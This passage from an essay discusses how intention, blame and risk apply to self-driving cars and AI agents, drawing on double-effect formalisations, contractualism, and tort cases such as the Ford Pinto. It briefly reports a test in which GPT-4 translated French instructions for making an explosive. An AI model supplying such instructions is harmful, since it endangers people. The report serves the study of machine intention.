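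A value near 1 is evidence of intent if the gap between the two extremes is large enough that the car's choice mattered. In the ordinary pass, keeping right scores 1 because no other option is as likely to hit the cyclist. But if waiting carries no risk, the gap is only 4 in 100,000, far too small to support a conclusion. For the swerve, where impact is certain, the score and the gap are both 1 in the verge and buffer cases. The measure shows that the car's choice made the collision as likely as possible, but not whether the collision helped the car achieve its goal.

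### Testing for intention from outside

Ward and colleagues also use their definition to design an experiment that needs no access to the software. The tester guarantees an outcome and sees whether the system changes its behaviour. In one trial, they instructed GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, to make a user say "banana". It gave hints about yellow fruit and stopped once the user said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

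Testers could run a similar test on a car by removing the cyclist from a simulated crash. If the car still swerves, hitting the cyclist wasn't the reason it swerved. In the buffer case, the options would tie at 0.9 with the cyclist removed, so the testers would need to add a small penalty for swerving to get a clear answer.

The test can give misleading results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused after the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the English name of the explosive may have changed how GPT-4 represented the text, or how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. Removing a cyclist from a scene could likewise change how a car's network classifies the whole road.

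*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) builds benchmarks from the same test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments can identify an agent's goal under strong assumptions, such as that the agent always acts optimally and that its behaviour carries over perfectly to new environments. But it considers these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that covers the measurement of intention, describes agreement on a formal definition of intention as an open problem.

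### Programming double effect

If minimising harm leaves out the distinction between means and side effects, designers can try to add it. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) expresses the doctrine in a formal logic that represents what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. The paper's program applies four conditions close to Mangan's, but replaces the proportionate reason with a net benefit above a set amount. To test whether a bad effect is a means to a good one, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect and checks whether the good effect still follows.

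They ran the program on two cases in which a runaway tram threatens two people. Diverting the tram onto a side track, where it would kill a third person, met every condition. Pushing that person in front of the tram failed only the condition on means. Each simulation took about a second.

With the cyclist deleted, the verge still stops the car, but in the buffer case nothing is left to stop it. The program would therefore permit only the swerve onto the verge. It makes no difference whether the model separates the impact from the injury, because the whole cyclist is deleted. The deletion is crude, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that it gives less intuitive results when the same thing figures in both the good and the bad effect. Suppose a car brakes hard to save its passenger and injures the passenger's neck. Without the passenger there is nobody to save, so the program would seem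 to classify the neck injury as the means of saving them.

The program also needs information about what the agent intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving systems that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies with the doctrine. They conclude that nobody can verify a system that is a complete black box. Their program also cannot handle uncertainty, although they were working on a probabilistic version.

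HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a software library that Felix Lindner and colleagues presented in the same year. People write a causal model of a situation that lists the possible actions, their consequences and a value for each consequence. The software then checks whether an action satisfies the logical formulas for a chosen principle. Dennis (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, gives the formulas for double effect, under which the values must add up to more than zero and nothing bad may cause anything good. One thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) lists two further conditions from later work by Lindner's group, which resemble Mangan's first two.

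In the buffer case, the swerve benefits the passenger by 0.7 and harms the cyclist by 0.5, so the total is positive. It still fails HERA's test because a bad event, the impact, causes a good one, the car stopping. But if the programmer lists the impact as neutral and only the injury as bad, the swerve passes, because the injury doesn't stop the car. Bennett's bomber could easily pass in the same way.

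HERA can represent several moral theories. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) reports that it also covers consequentialist calculation, and *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) adds a check on whether an action treats somebody merely as a means. These are demonstrations on small, handwritten models. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) objects that an agent using HERA can't revise its causal model when circumstances change, and a car's circumstances change several times a second. The formulas for double effect also contain no probabilities and treat each consequence as either happening or not.

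Designers can now also state the doctrine of double effect in ordinary language. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a duty-based AI agent, and one article of that constitution covers the doctrine. The article does not specify how likely a foreseen harm may be.

A planner that already works with probabilities could adopt a milder form of the doctrine by giving extra weight to harm that serves as a means, for example by multiplying it by *k*. In the buffer case, the wall becomes the better choice when 0.2 + 0.5*k* > 0.9, or *k* > 1.4. This threshold doesn't depend on *p* because, as with the assassin's long shot, the benefit comes only if the harm does.

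The extra weight would lead the planner to accept a harm of 0.9, all of it borne by the passenger, when it could have had a total of 0.7. Anyone who agrees with Thomson and Scanlon that intentions don't determine what is permissible may doubt that the extra weight justifies the added harm. But they could still accept a rule against using people as buffers, because whether the cyclist stops the car is a fact about the crash, not about anybody's state of mind.

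### From a reflex to a rule

A driver who swerves into a cyclist after half a second's warning has a good excuse. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, some reflexes aren't intended actions. They discuss a climber who is holding a companion on a rope and realises that letting go would save his own life. The thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. He has no alternative at that moment, so he doesn't intend the action. A programmer who writes a rule for swerving does have alternatives, so if the rule sends a car into a cyclist, the programmer chose that rule deliberately, however quickly the crash happens.

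That is the case for blaming designers more than drivers, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame expresses it in numbers. Compared with a particular alternative, the degree of blame for a bad outcome is

$$\delta\cdot\frac{N-c}{N}$$

Here *δ* is how much less likely the alternative would have made the outcome, and *c* is the extra burden it would have placed on the agent, including time and mental effort. *N* sets how much that burden counts as an excuse. Suppose another manoeuvre would have cut the chance of hitting the cyclist by 30 percentage points. For a startled driver, the burden of finding it in time might be 9 on a scale where *N* is 10, which gives a degree of blame of 0.03. For a programmer it might be 1, which gives 0.27. With these invented burdens, the programmer is nine times as blameworthy for the same manoeuvre.

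The formula also limits the argument, because a programmer who chose the rule that made the cyclist's injury least likely has a *δ* of zero and bears no blame for the injury, however long they thought about it. A deliberate choice also doesn't have to include an intention to harm. Planning makes a murder seem worse because the death is what the murderer planned. Programmers who let a car swerve onto a soft verge know that it will sometimes hit somebody, but their plan doesn't depend on anyone being hit. If they wrote a rule for using cyclists as buffers, their plan would depend on cyclists being hit, even if they didn't know who the cyclists would be.

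Foresight also makes better choices possible. Unlike a driver with half a second to react, a design team can simulate a manoeuvre thousands of times, ask cyclists what they think of it, and publish the rule before anybody gets hurt. Hospitals write triage rules before a disaster for similar reasons. People want these rules because they are more deliberate than a medic's snap decisions, and the hospital has to answer for them. Designers should not be able to reduce their blame by thinking less.

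The driver's excuse is limited too, because it covers the last half-second but not speeding, drinking or using a phone beforehand. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner wouldn't judge a drunk driver by the driver's own estimate of the risk, which may have been very low. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, add that in criminal law, provocation, a momentary and reasonable loss of control, can reduce guilt without removing it.

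### Leaving the risks to a network

Ashton and Franklin are mainly concerned with learned systems that resemble reflexes. A "model-free" agent learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation, then looks up that action without predicting its results. They argue that such an agent can still have intentions, because people act intentionally out of habit and a common legal definition of intent requires a desire and a belief but no planning.

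Suppose designers train a car of this kind in a simulator, with a penalty equal to total harm. In buffer cases, the penalty is 0.7 for swerving and 0.9 for hitting the wall. If the simulator includes enough of these crashes, training will tend to produce a car that steers at cyclists, although nobody wrote such a rule.

The designers didn't intend this harm, because they chose the algorithm's structure to reduce injuries. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition of intention to design, so that an outcome counts as intentional if the designers chose the structure in order to cause it.

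Ignorance may not clear a planner's designers of blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who honestly believes that a drug is safe for a patient with a heart condition, but who was too lazy to read the warnings. They would judge the doctor by the probability of harm that the warnings would have revealed. A neural network has no such warnings, but its designers can run the simulated crash with and without the cyclist. If they never try, they are partly responsible for their ignorance. Ashton notes that courts have sometimes treated deliberate ignorance of a fact as knowledge of it.

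Designers are less responsible for a risk that no reasonable test would have found. They may also be right to use a learned system if it injures fewer people than a planner with explicit weights would. But they choose the learned system deliberately, so the driver's excuse doesn't apply to that choice.

Each member of the team may have another excuse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. Any one of them can say that fishing less would have made no difference, so each gets little blame, although together they could have saved the fish. The engineer who set the training penalty, the one who built the simulator and the manager who approved the car could each say something similar. As a group, however, they could have tested for the problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members.

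Judging designers less harshly when their systems leave the risks implicit would also give companies a reason to keep them implicit. A company that publishes the weight its cars give to a cyclist's injury gives critics a number to attack. A competitor may have trained a network that treats cyclists worse, but critics would have to run their own tests to find out.

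## Is a fleet's small risk still a risk when deaths are nearly certain?

A team that approves a self-driving car's software approves it for every trip the fleet will make. Suppose the cars cause five deaths per billion miles. A ten-mile trip then has a 1 in 20 million chance of killing somebody, which is too small for most riders to think about. Over 200 million such trips, the expected number of deaths is ten. If the trips are independent, the chance that nobody dies is

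$$\left(1-\frac{1}{20{,}000{,}000}\right)^{200{,}000{,}000}\approx e^{-10}\approx 0.005\%$$

Two hundred million trips is not a fanciful number. A fleet that gave 1.5 million rides a month would reach it in about eleven years. The maker of the imagined fleet could say that it only ever imposes tiny risks. A critic could reply that it has chosen ten deaths. (Since the harm is nearly always a death, "risk" in this section means probability alone.)

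Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that a small risk to each person and a nearly certain number of deaths can be descriptions of the same conduct. If a flu vaccine kills one person in a million and ten million people receive it, "one in a million" and "ten deaths" describe the same injections. Fried criticises the philosopher James Lenman for treating them as morally different. Lenman thinks a person may go for a drive partly because the risk is so small, but a government setting speed limits must be stricter, partly because somebody in a large population is sure to be hurt. Fried objects that, on this view, a driver's duty to other people could allow driving through town at 40 mph, while the government would have to hold the same driver to 25.

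A difference in information may explain Lenman's contrast better. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, notes that the chance of killing someone on a trip to the shop may be too small for the driver to consider, while a regulator who can see thousands of trips can consider the pattern when setting the rules. A fleet's maker can see the pattern too. The maker hasn't picked out who will die, and the deaths are a side effect, but it has to justify a policy that will kill about ten people. That is harder than justifying one trip that will almost certainly kill nobody.

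### Justifying the policy to each person

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Only individuals can object, and their objections can't be added together. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. A utilitarian would let Ann die if there were enough headaches, but a contractualist would save her however many there were, because no one with a headache has a complaint nearly as strong as hers.

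Ann's fate is certain, but nobody knows who the fleet will kill. Ex ante contractualists compare people's prospects before the outcome is known, so they discount each person's complaint by the probability of the harm. Johann Frick has developed this view in detail. Ex post contractualists consider the people whom the policy will eventually harm and give their complaints full weight. Sophia Reibetanz argued that if we know a principle will harm someone, that person's complaint should reflect the whole harm, even though we can't yet say who that person is. Scanlon took the same side in his early work.

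Suppose the maker could choose a more cautious setting that adds a minute to every trip and cuts the expected deaths from ten to nine. The risk of each trip falls by 1 in 200 million. At $9.4 million per death avoided, that reduction is worth less than five cents, so if the riders are also the people at risk, few of them would want to wait. The ex post view favors the slower setting, because somebody would lose their life under the faster one, while the extra caution takes only a minute a trip from anyone, even though those minutes add up to about 380 years. The same reasoning would support adding more minutes until the cars hardly moved.

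Fried calls this result "moral gridlock", a term borrowed from the economist and philosopher John Broome. This is the paralysis problem again, because almost every useful activity eventually kills someone, and that person could have vetoed it.

The complaints of people a fleet would kill are less likely to rule it out if it replaces human drivers. If those drivers would have killed twenty people on the same trips, those twenty have equally strong complaints against banning the fleet. Scanlon lets numbers break ties between equally strong complaints, so the fleet may run because it would kill fewer people. But if the alternative is a slower setting or no trip at all, the complaints against the fleet rule it out again.

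Endörfer's *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025) limits the veto to foreseeable harms, roughly those with at least one expected victim. The fleet reaches that point at 20 million trips. The chance of at least one death is then only about 63%, although Endörfer equates one expected victim with a near-certainty that somebody will be harmed. The limit also brings back the problem of combining acts that are each below a threshold. If a hundred companies each made two million trips, every company would have about a 10% chance of killing anyone, and together they would kill about ten people.

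Frick's main argument for the ex ante view starts with a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one leg permanently paralysed. A second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 children will die. Ex post contractualists have to choose the first, because a death is worse than a paralysed leg. Frick asks what we would choose for one child. Rüger supposes that full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, which makes the first vaccine worth 8 to the child and the second 9.99. The second is better in expectation for every child, and we could tell each of them that.

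The ex ante view also gives grounds to object to how a risk is distributed, which a count of deaths doesn't measure. A third vaccine in Frick's example fully protects everyone except 1,000 identified children, whose genes make it useless to them. About as many children die as with the second vaccine, but these children had no chance of being protected. Similarly, suppose a fleet causes ten deaths among a million residents. If they share the risk equally, each faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed. If the software often fails to recognise wheelchairs, and all ten deaths fall among 1,000 wheelchair users, each of those users faces a 1 in 100 chance. On the ex ante view, the second fleet is much more objectionable. On the ex post view, as Frick interprets it, there is no difference between the two, since somebody is sure to die either way.

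### Objections to judging by prospects

Fried thinks the ex post view proves too much, but that the ex ante view adds little to utilitarianism. People who know only their prospects will usually prefer the rule with the best average result, which a utilitarian would recommend anyway. Fried allows an exception where some people face more risk than others, but thinks we seldom know enough about such differences to act on them. We may know enough more often when a fleet records its near misses.

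Rüger objects that the ex ante view gives ignorance too much weight. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and makes you choose whether he shoots at the one box of ordinary glass or the 25 of thicker glass. Shooting at the ordinary box will kill the person inside. Shooting at the others will kill nobody, but the splinters will permanently disfigure the 25 people in them. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will say to spare her. But suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. If a disfigured life is worth 9.5 out of 10, each hostage's prospects are worth 9.62 if you choose the ordinary box and 9.52 if you choose the others. Ex ante contractualists must now let the villain kill whoever is in the ordinary box, to spare 25 people a much smaller harm. Rüger can't see why it should matter that the boxes are opaque.

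The objection is serious for fleets, because a maker could weaken the complaints against its software by not finding out whom the software endangers. Frick's partial answer is that ignorance excuses a policy only when finding out would cost more than can be justified. Testing whether a car recognises wheelchairs is cheap, so the maker couldn't use that excuse. The answer doesn't help with the glass boxes, because nobody can look inside them.

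Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021) proposes discounting complaints only for objective risk. It is already settled who is in the ordinary box, so that person's complaint would keep its full weight. It may not yet be settled who the fleet's victims will be, in which case their complaints would be discounted. But Rüger doubts that objective probabilities exist at the physical level. If they don't, no complaint would be discounted, and Steuwer's view seems to give the same answers as the ex post view.

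Endörfer objects that the ex ante view is callous once the harm has happened. In one example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm when debris falls from an airliner. He and ten million others living under flight paths each faced a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. A compensation scheme could pay $500,000 to anyone who is hit, or pay everyone at risk 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. Both options have an expected value of 50 cents per person. If the advance payment rises to a dollar, people who care only about their expected payoff will prefer it, even though Jeb would then receive only a dollar for the loss of his arm.

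The ex post view does better here because it requires generous payment to the people who are actually injured. If fully compensated, they would also have little reason to veto air travel. But this, like McCarthy's guarantee of compensation, is less convincing for deaths, such as the fleet's ten.

Scanlon has moved closer to Frick's view. In *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013), he accepts that risk should sometimes be assessed ex ante.

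### Identified and statistical victims

Frances Kamm thinks a town may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. But she thinks the town may not fit an ambulance with a device that stops it from braking for a pedestrian whenever five patients would die if it braked, even though this also saves five people for each one killed. Her reason is that by the time the device operates, the risk can no longer be in the pedestrian's interest. A self-driving car's software is much like this device. Its designers write the rule before anyone knows who the victims will be, and the car applies it after its cameras have detected a particular person.

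Scanlon made a similar distinction. He thought we must interrupt a World Cup broadcast to spare one trapped technician an hour of severe pain, however many people are watching. But he thought we may build new transmission towers, with adequate precautions, even though we know that some workers will probably suffer just as badly.

Fried argues that these judgements mix the two views, giving full weight to a harm when we know who will suffer it and discounting it when we don't. Reibetanz showed a problem with this mixed view. A hundred labourers are working in a field that contains an unexploded mine. One person can disarm it but will certainly catch pneumonia. Otherwise the mine will injure one labourer, ten times as badly as pneumonia would. Because each labourer has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being injured, each one's complaint counts for only a tenth as much as the pneumonia, so the mixed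 view permits leaving the mine in place. Even people who accept the mixed view find this unacceptable. Fried suspects that a certain death close at hand affects our emotions especially strongly, and that this explains the preference for identified victims better than any moral difference does.

Frick defends the preference with another case, in which we can either rescue one trapped miner or spend the money on cutting the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 others. The safety work would save two lives on average, but none of the hundred has as strong a claim as the trapped miner. Frick admits that favoring the trapped miner goes too far if the safety work would cover 1,000 miners and save 20 lives on average, and he turns to principles outside contractualism to explain why. A fleet normally puts large numbers of people at risk, so judging its risks would have to rely heavily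 on those other principles.

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, offers an ex post reason to favour people we know to exist. Suppose you must either fire a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at somebody, or destroy an opaque box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Either option has the same chance of killing someone. Zameska thinks you should destroy the box, because contractualists owe a justification to actual people, and the box may not contain anyone.

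A similar choice arises when a car passes between a visible cyclist and a parked van that may hide a child. If the expected harms are equal, Zameska's argument seems to favour protecting the cyclist. But the maker knows that over a million such passes, some of the vans will hide children. The maker is therefore choosing between two groups of real people, even though each car's choice seems to be between a real person and a possible one.

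### Whose choice is the machine making?

Thoma's "moral proxy problem" is the question of whether a machine stands in for its user or for whoever sets policy for all the machines. The answer matters because the two may reasonably differ in how cautious they are. Suppose one option brings a certain loss of 1, while another has a 1% chance of a loss of 80 and otherwise no loss. The gamble loses 0.8 on average, but a cautious person who faces the choice once may prefer the certain loss.

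| Independent choices | Cost of the certain option | Average cost of the gamble | Chance that the gamble costs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1% |
| 100 | 100 | 80 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | practically zero |

Over a million choices, the gamble's total cost has about a 95% chance of falling within 16,000 of the average, so always being cautious wastes about 200,000. But as the number of choices grows, the chance of doing worse by gambling rises before it falls, so somebody who will make a hundred such choices in a lifetime still has some reason to be cautious.

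Thoma's driving example has the same structure. A car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a person stumbling at the roadside, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Thoma expects that many drivers, even with time to reflect, would stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

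Thoma finds the cautious choice of staying in the lane neither irrational nor immoral in a single case. It seems harder to defend than caution with one's own money, because the person at the roadside bears the risk. An ex ante contractualist would change lanes even in a single case, since staying exposes that person to three times the risk that changing lanes would pose to either passenger.

Engineers normally design a machine to maximise the expected value of a score, which makes it risk neutral, meaning that the spread of possible scores around the average doesn't affect its choices. Thoma points out that this looks like a technical default but already favours the policymaker's perspective over the user's. An engineer who builds in caution for the user's sake accepts a total score across the fleet that is almost certainly worse.

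One argument for the user's side is that people reasonably disagree about risk, and a company or government that imposes one attitude on every machine takes over decisions that individuals used to make. Thoma also thinks it is unfair to hold users responsible for choices that make sense only across the whole fleet. Designers could let users set how cautious the machine is. If designers don't know what a user would want, they could adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

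On the other side, designers decide thousands of cases at once. Thoma observes that often nobody was in that position before machines took over, because laws and guidelines left so much to individual drivers and doctors. Designers who act only for the user have to ignore extra deaths that they can predict. For cars, this seems the stronger argument, since many of the people killed would never have chosen the car or its settings.

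### Agents that act for one person

Users have a better claim to set an agent's attitude to risk when they bear the loss themselves. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) divide AI agents that carry out complex tasks with little supervision into proxies, which should copy their users' attitudes to risk, and off-the-shelf tools, whose attitudes the developer sets or tightly limits. In their example, Nate and Kate both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. The fashionable one takes no bookings, and each person has a 50% chance of getting in. Nate tries his luck and Kate books the mediocre one. An assistant that maximised expected value would send Kate to queue, even though it knew exactly how much she liked each restaurant.

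Caution matters much more when the stakes are high. For example, one bet wins 10 or loses 1 on a coin toss, and another wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, so a risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer either, but hardly any user would be indifferent between them.

Copying a user's attitude to risk is difficult because people don't apply a consistent formula. In a test that the economist Maurice Allais devised, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a bet with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both pairs, choosing the bet with the $5 million prize means giving up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, so no fixed values for the sums can explain both preferences. An agent that learned from questionnaires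 might also learn the wrong attitude, since Clatterbuck and colleagues report that hypothetical choices don't predict real ones.

They also warn that an agent that matches a reckless user's attitude to risk could endanger other people. A proxy's freedom should therefore depend on whom a mistake would harm. Kate's assistant can take as much or as little risk as she likes when choosing her dinner, but her taste for risk is no reason for her car to pass closer to a cyclist.

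### When every copy has the same fault

The case for neutrality about risk depends on the gambles being independent, which Thoma assumes explicitly. Copies of one program are not fully independent, because an update that misreads a new kind of road sign will misread it in every car. If all million gambles turn out the same way, there is a 1% chance of losing 80 million and a 99% chance of losing nothing. The expected loss is still 800,000, but the policymaker faces the individual's gamble with the stakes multiplied by a million, and has the same reason to be cautious.

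Even a slight connection between the choices matters. If *σ* is the standard deviation of one gamble's cost (about 8 here), *N* is the number of choices and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of the total is

$$\sigma\sqrt{N\,\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

This is about 8,000 for a million uncorrelated choices. A correlation of 0.001 raises it to about 252,000, more than the 200,000 that gambling saves on average.

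The calculation also changes when deaths are correlated. A second fleet might have no ordinary accidents but a 1% chance of a faulty update that kills 1,000 people before anybody can stop the cars. The expected number of deaths is again ten, but the chance that nobody dies is now 99% instead of 0.005%. On Endörfer's account, a death is no longer foreseeable in the sense that gives the eventual victims a veto, so the ex post objection to the fleet is weaker. Yet many people would fear the second fleet more than the first, and they might well be right, since a thousand deaths at once could overwhelm hospitals in a way that ten spread over several years would not.

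The same problem affects other agents. A million investors might each reasonably accept a small chance of a large loss, but if their trading agents run on the same model and misread the same news, the agents will all sell at once and make the loss larger for everyone. Developers can make the agents' errors somewhat more independent by releasing an update to a few users first, or by running differently built systems side by side. Both precautions have drawbacks. A gradual release, for example, also delays updates that would have saved lives.

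## How does the law treat a harm that software weighed in advance?

If a fleet kills ten people over its lifetime, courts may hear ten separate cases. Each concerns the death of a particular person, but the court has to judge a decision that engineers made years earlier, when that death was only a probability. A planner that calculates risk may have recorded its estimates of how likely the collision was and how much harm it would cause. That record could clear the company or be the most damaging evidence against it.

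### Kinds of fault

The Model Penal Code, a model statute that has influenced the criminal law of many American states, grades fault as purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, uses similar categories. It also includes strict liability, under which a company may have to pay even if it took all reasonable care. The table applies these ideas to a company whose self-driving car injures a cyclist.

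| Basis of liability | What matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The company's product caused the harm | A cracked steering part gets past careful inspectors |
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care, whether or not it noticed the danger | Nobody tests how closely the car passes cyclists |
| Recklessness | It knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead | Tests show dangerously close passes, and managers release the software anyway |
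| Knowledge | It was practically certain that the harm would follow | An operator orders the car through a group of cyclists blocking the lane |
| Purpose | The harm was its goal or a means to it | A programmer writes a rule for using cyclists as buffers |

Strict liability depends on the result, purpose depends on what the company was aiming for, and the three categories between them depend on what it knew or should have known. But results matter almost everywhere in tort law, because a negligence claim normally requires an injury. A driver who reads messages at the wheel and gets home safely owes no compensation, although the police may still charge them with an offence.

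### The Hand test

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke loose in New York harbour should have kept somebody on board. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

$$B < PL$$

Suppose a $4 part would remove a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 million loss. *PL*, which engineers call risk, is $10. That is more than the part costs, so a company that leaves it out is negligent. If the part removed only a third of the chance, it would save about $3.33 on average, which is less than it costs, and the company could leave it out.

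Fitting a $4 part to a million cars costs $4 million and prevents one expected loss of $10 million, so the part is worth its cost whether the calculation covers one car or a million. But a jury hears the case after the accident, when it is natural to compare a $4 part with a $10 million loss that has already happened.

The test also ignores who bears the loss. If the lorry beside the cyclist were fast enough to double the harm to the car's passenger, the test would favour keeping right, even though the cyclist would then bear about 86% of the expected harm. Judges seldom read Hand's formula to juries. They usually tell jurors only that the defendant had to take reasonable care, so jurors may reach a different answer without misunderstanding their instructions.

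### Ford, General Motors and the price of a life

In 1972 another car ran into the back of a Ford Pinto that had stopped on a California freeway, and the Pinto caught fire. The driver died, and the passenger, thirteen-year-old Richard Grimshaw, was badly hurt. A jury awarded $2.5 million in compensation to Grimshaw and $600,000 for the driver's death. It added $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, but the judge cut these to $3.5 million.

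Ford weighed burn deaths against costs in a study that is popularly remembered as a calculation that letting Pinto passengers burn would be cheaper than fixing the tank. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) explains that the study dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and that Ford carried it out because regulators were considering a new safety rule. A change costing $11 a vehicle would have cost $137.5 million in all, which implies 12.5 million vehicles, and Ford put the benefits at only $49.6 million. Viscusi says that lawyers used the study in court to make Ford look callous, though accounts differ on whether the Grimshaw jury saw it. The appeal court had other grounds for upholding the reduced award, including evidence that Ford knew from crash tests that the tank was vulnerable and put off cheap repairs.

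Ford's study valued each burn death at $200,000, which Viscusi traces to the compensation that courts typically awarded for a death. Such awards mainly replace the family's lost income. It is usually worth spending far more than that to prevent a death.

In 1973, an engineer working on fuel fires for General Motors valued a life at the same $200,000 and concluded that preventing all such fires in new cars would be worth $2.20 a car. Lawyers later argued that GM could have moved the tank out of danger for $8.59 a car. At $7 million a life, which Viscusi gives as the typical estimate when the case came to trial, preventing the fires would have been worth $77 a car. Both values assume 55 deaths for every five million cars. GM's arithmetic was sound, but whether moving the tank passes the Hand test depends on the value put on a life. At that death rate, it passes if a life is worth more than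 about $780,000.

That memo was central to a 1999 trial over a Chevrolet Malibu fire that severely burned six people. The jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. One juror complained that to the company people were "just like numbers". In another case, a six-year-old boy died after being thrown from a Chrysler minivan. A better door latch would have cost 50 cents a vehicle plus $100,000 for tooling. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages.

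These awards are a poor guide to what companies ended up paying. The judge in the Malibu case cut the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion, and an appeal court overturned the award against Chrysler. We also can't tell from the trials what angered the jurors. It might have been the low value placed on a life, the failure to make a cheap repair, or the decision to do the calculation at all.

### Would a better calculation have helped?

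Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tried to separate these explanations. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service considered versions of a car accident that differed in whether and how the company had analysed the risk. Companies that had weighed risk against cost faced punitive damages more often, and even a sound analysis didn't make such damages less likely. When the company followed the methods of government agencies and used a higher value of life, the penalty went up. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to adjust from a number one has just seen. A company that corrected GM's mistake could therefore expect to pay more.

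The participants considered a written scenario alone, while real jurors hear both sides and argue with one another. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun finds the result unsurprising after the uproar over the Pinto. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert criticises related work by Viscusi and Reid Hastie, who argued that hindsight makes juries bad at setting punitive damages.

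Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* reports an experiment in which almost 500 potential jurors applied negligence rules worst when a large loss was very unlikely, which is the kind of case self-driving cars produce. A sample of state judges did better. But calling the jurors' answers errors assumes that reasonable care means passing the Hand test. Someone who thinks a company has no right to trade a stranger's safety for a cheaper car may understand the arithmetic and still reject the test. This defence works less well for jurors' harsher treatment of companies that placed a higher value on life. People who object to companies undervaluing life should be gentler with those that valued it more, so anchoring seems the better explanation there.

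Hindsight may be harder to correct than a low value of life. In a case about an escalator's emergency stop button, Judge Frank Easterbrook observed that the injured plaintiff appears "as a person, not a probability". Nobody knows who the button has protected. Likewise, a trial over a swerve that usually saves lives would have the injured cyclist in court but not the people the swerve saved.

Companies may respond by putting less about safety in writing. GM estimated in 2007 that recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch would cost $100 million, and began the recall only in 2014. GM counted thirteen deaths caused by the fault. At the government's figure of $9.1 million a life, those deaths alone came to $118 million, but Viscusi could find no GM analysis that weighed them. A GM memo had told staff to avoid words such as "safety" and "defect" in their reports. Viscusi suspects that fear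 of lawsuits helped create this culture, but admits that the link is unproven.

A written calculation can also help a defendant. A Texas court overturned punitive damages against Ford over a seat-belt part because the part was consistent with those that regulators' own analysis had found acceptable. A company with a sound calculation is probably better off showing it to a judge than to a jury. Fear of juries gives companies another reason to leave the weight their software assigns to a cyclist's injury implicit in a neural network.

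### When is a near-certain death intended?

In tort law, a person can intend a result without wanting it. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, applies this to people who act knowing that a result is "certain, or substantially certain" to follow. The law treats them as if they had desired that result, as Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. This idea of intention is much broader than the one in double effect. Under the tort rule, the tactical bomber who knows that the children in the hospital will die intends their deaths.

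Read literally, the rule would also cover a fleet expected to kill ten people, since the chance that nobody will die is only about 0.005%. It would cover railways, large building projects and ordinary car manufacturing too. Courts don't normally apply it this broadly. The *Restatement (Third)* recommends limiting the rule to cases where the defendant knows the harm will happen to a particular person, or to someone in a small class of people within a localised area.

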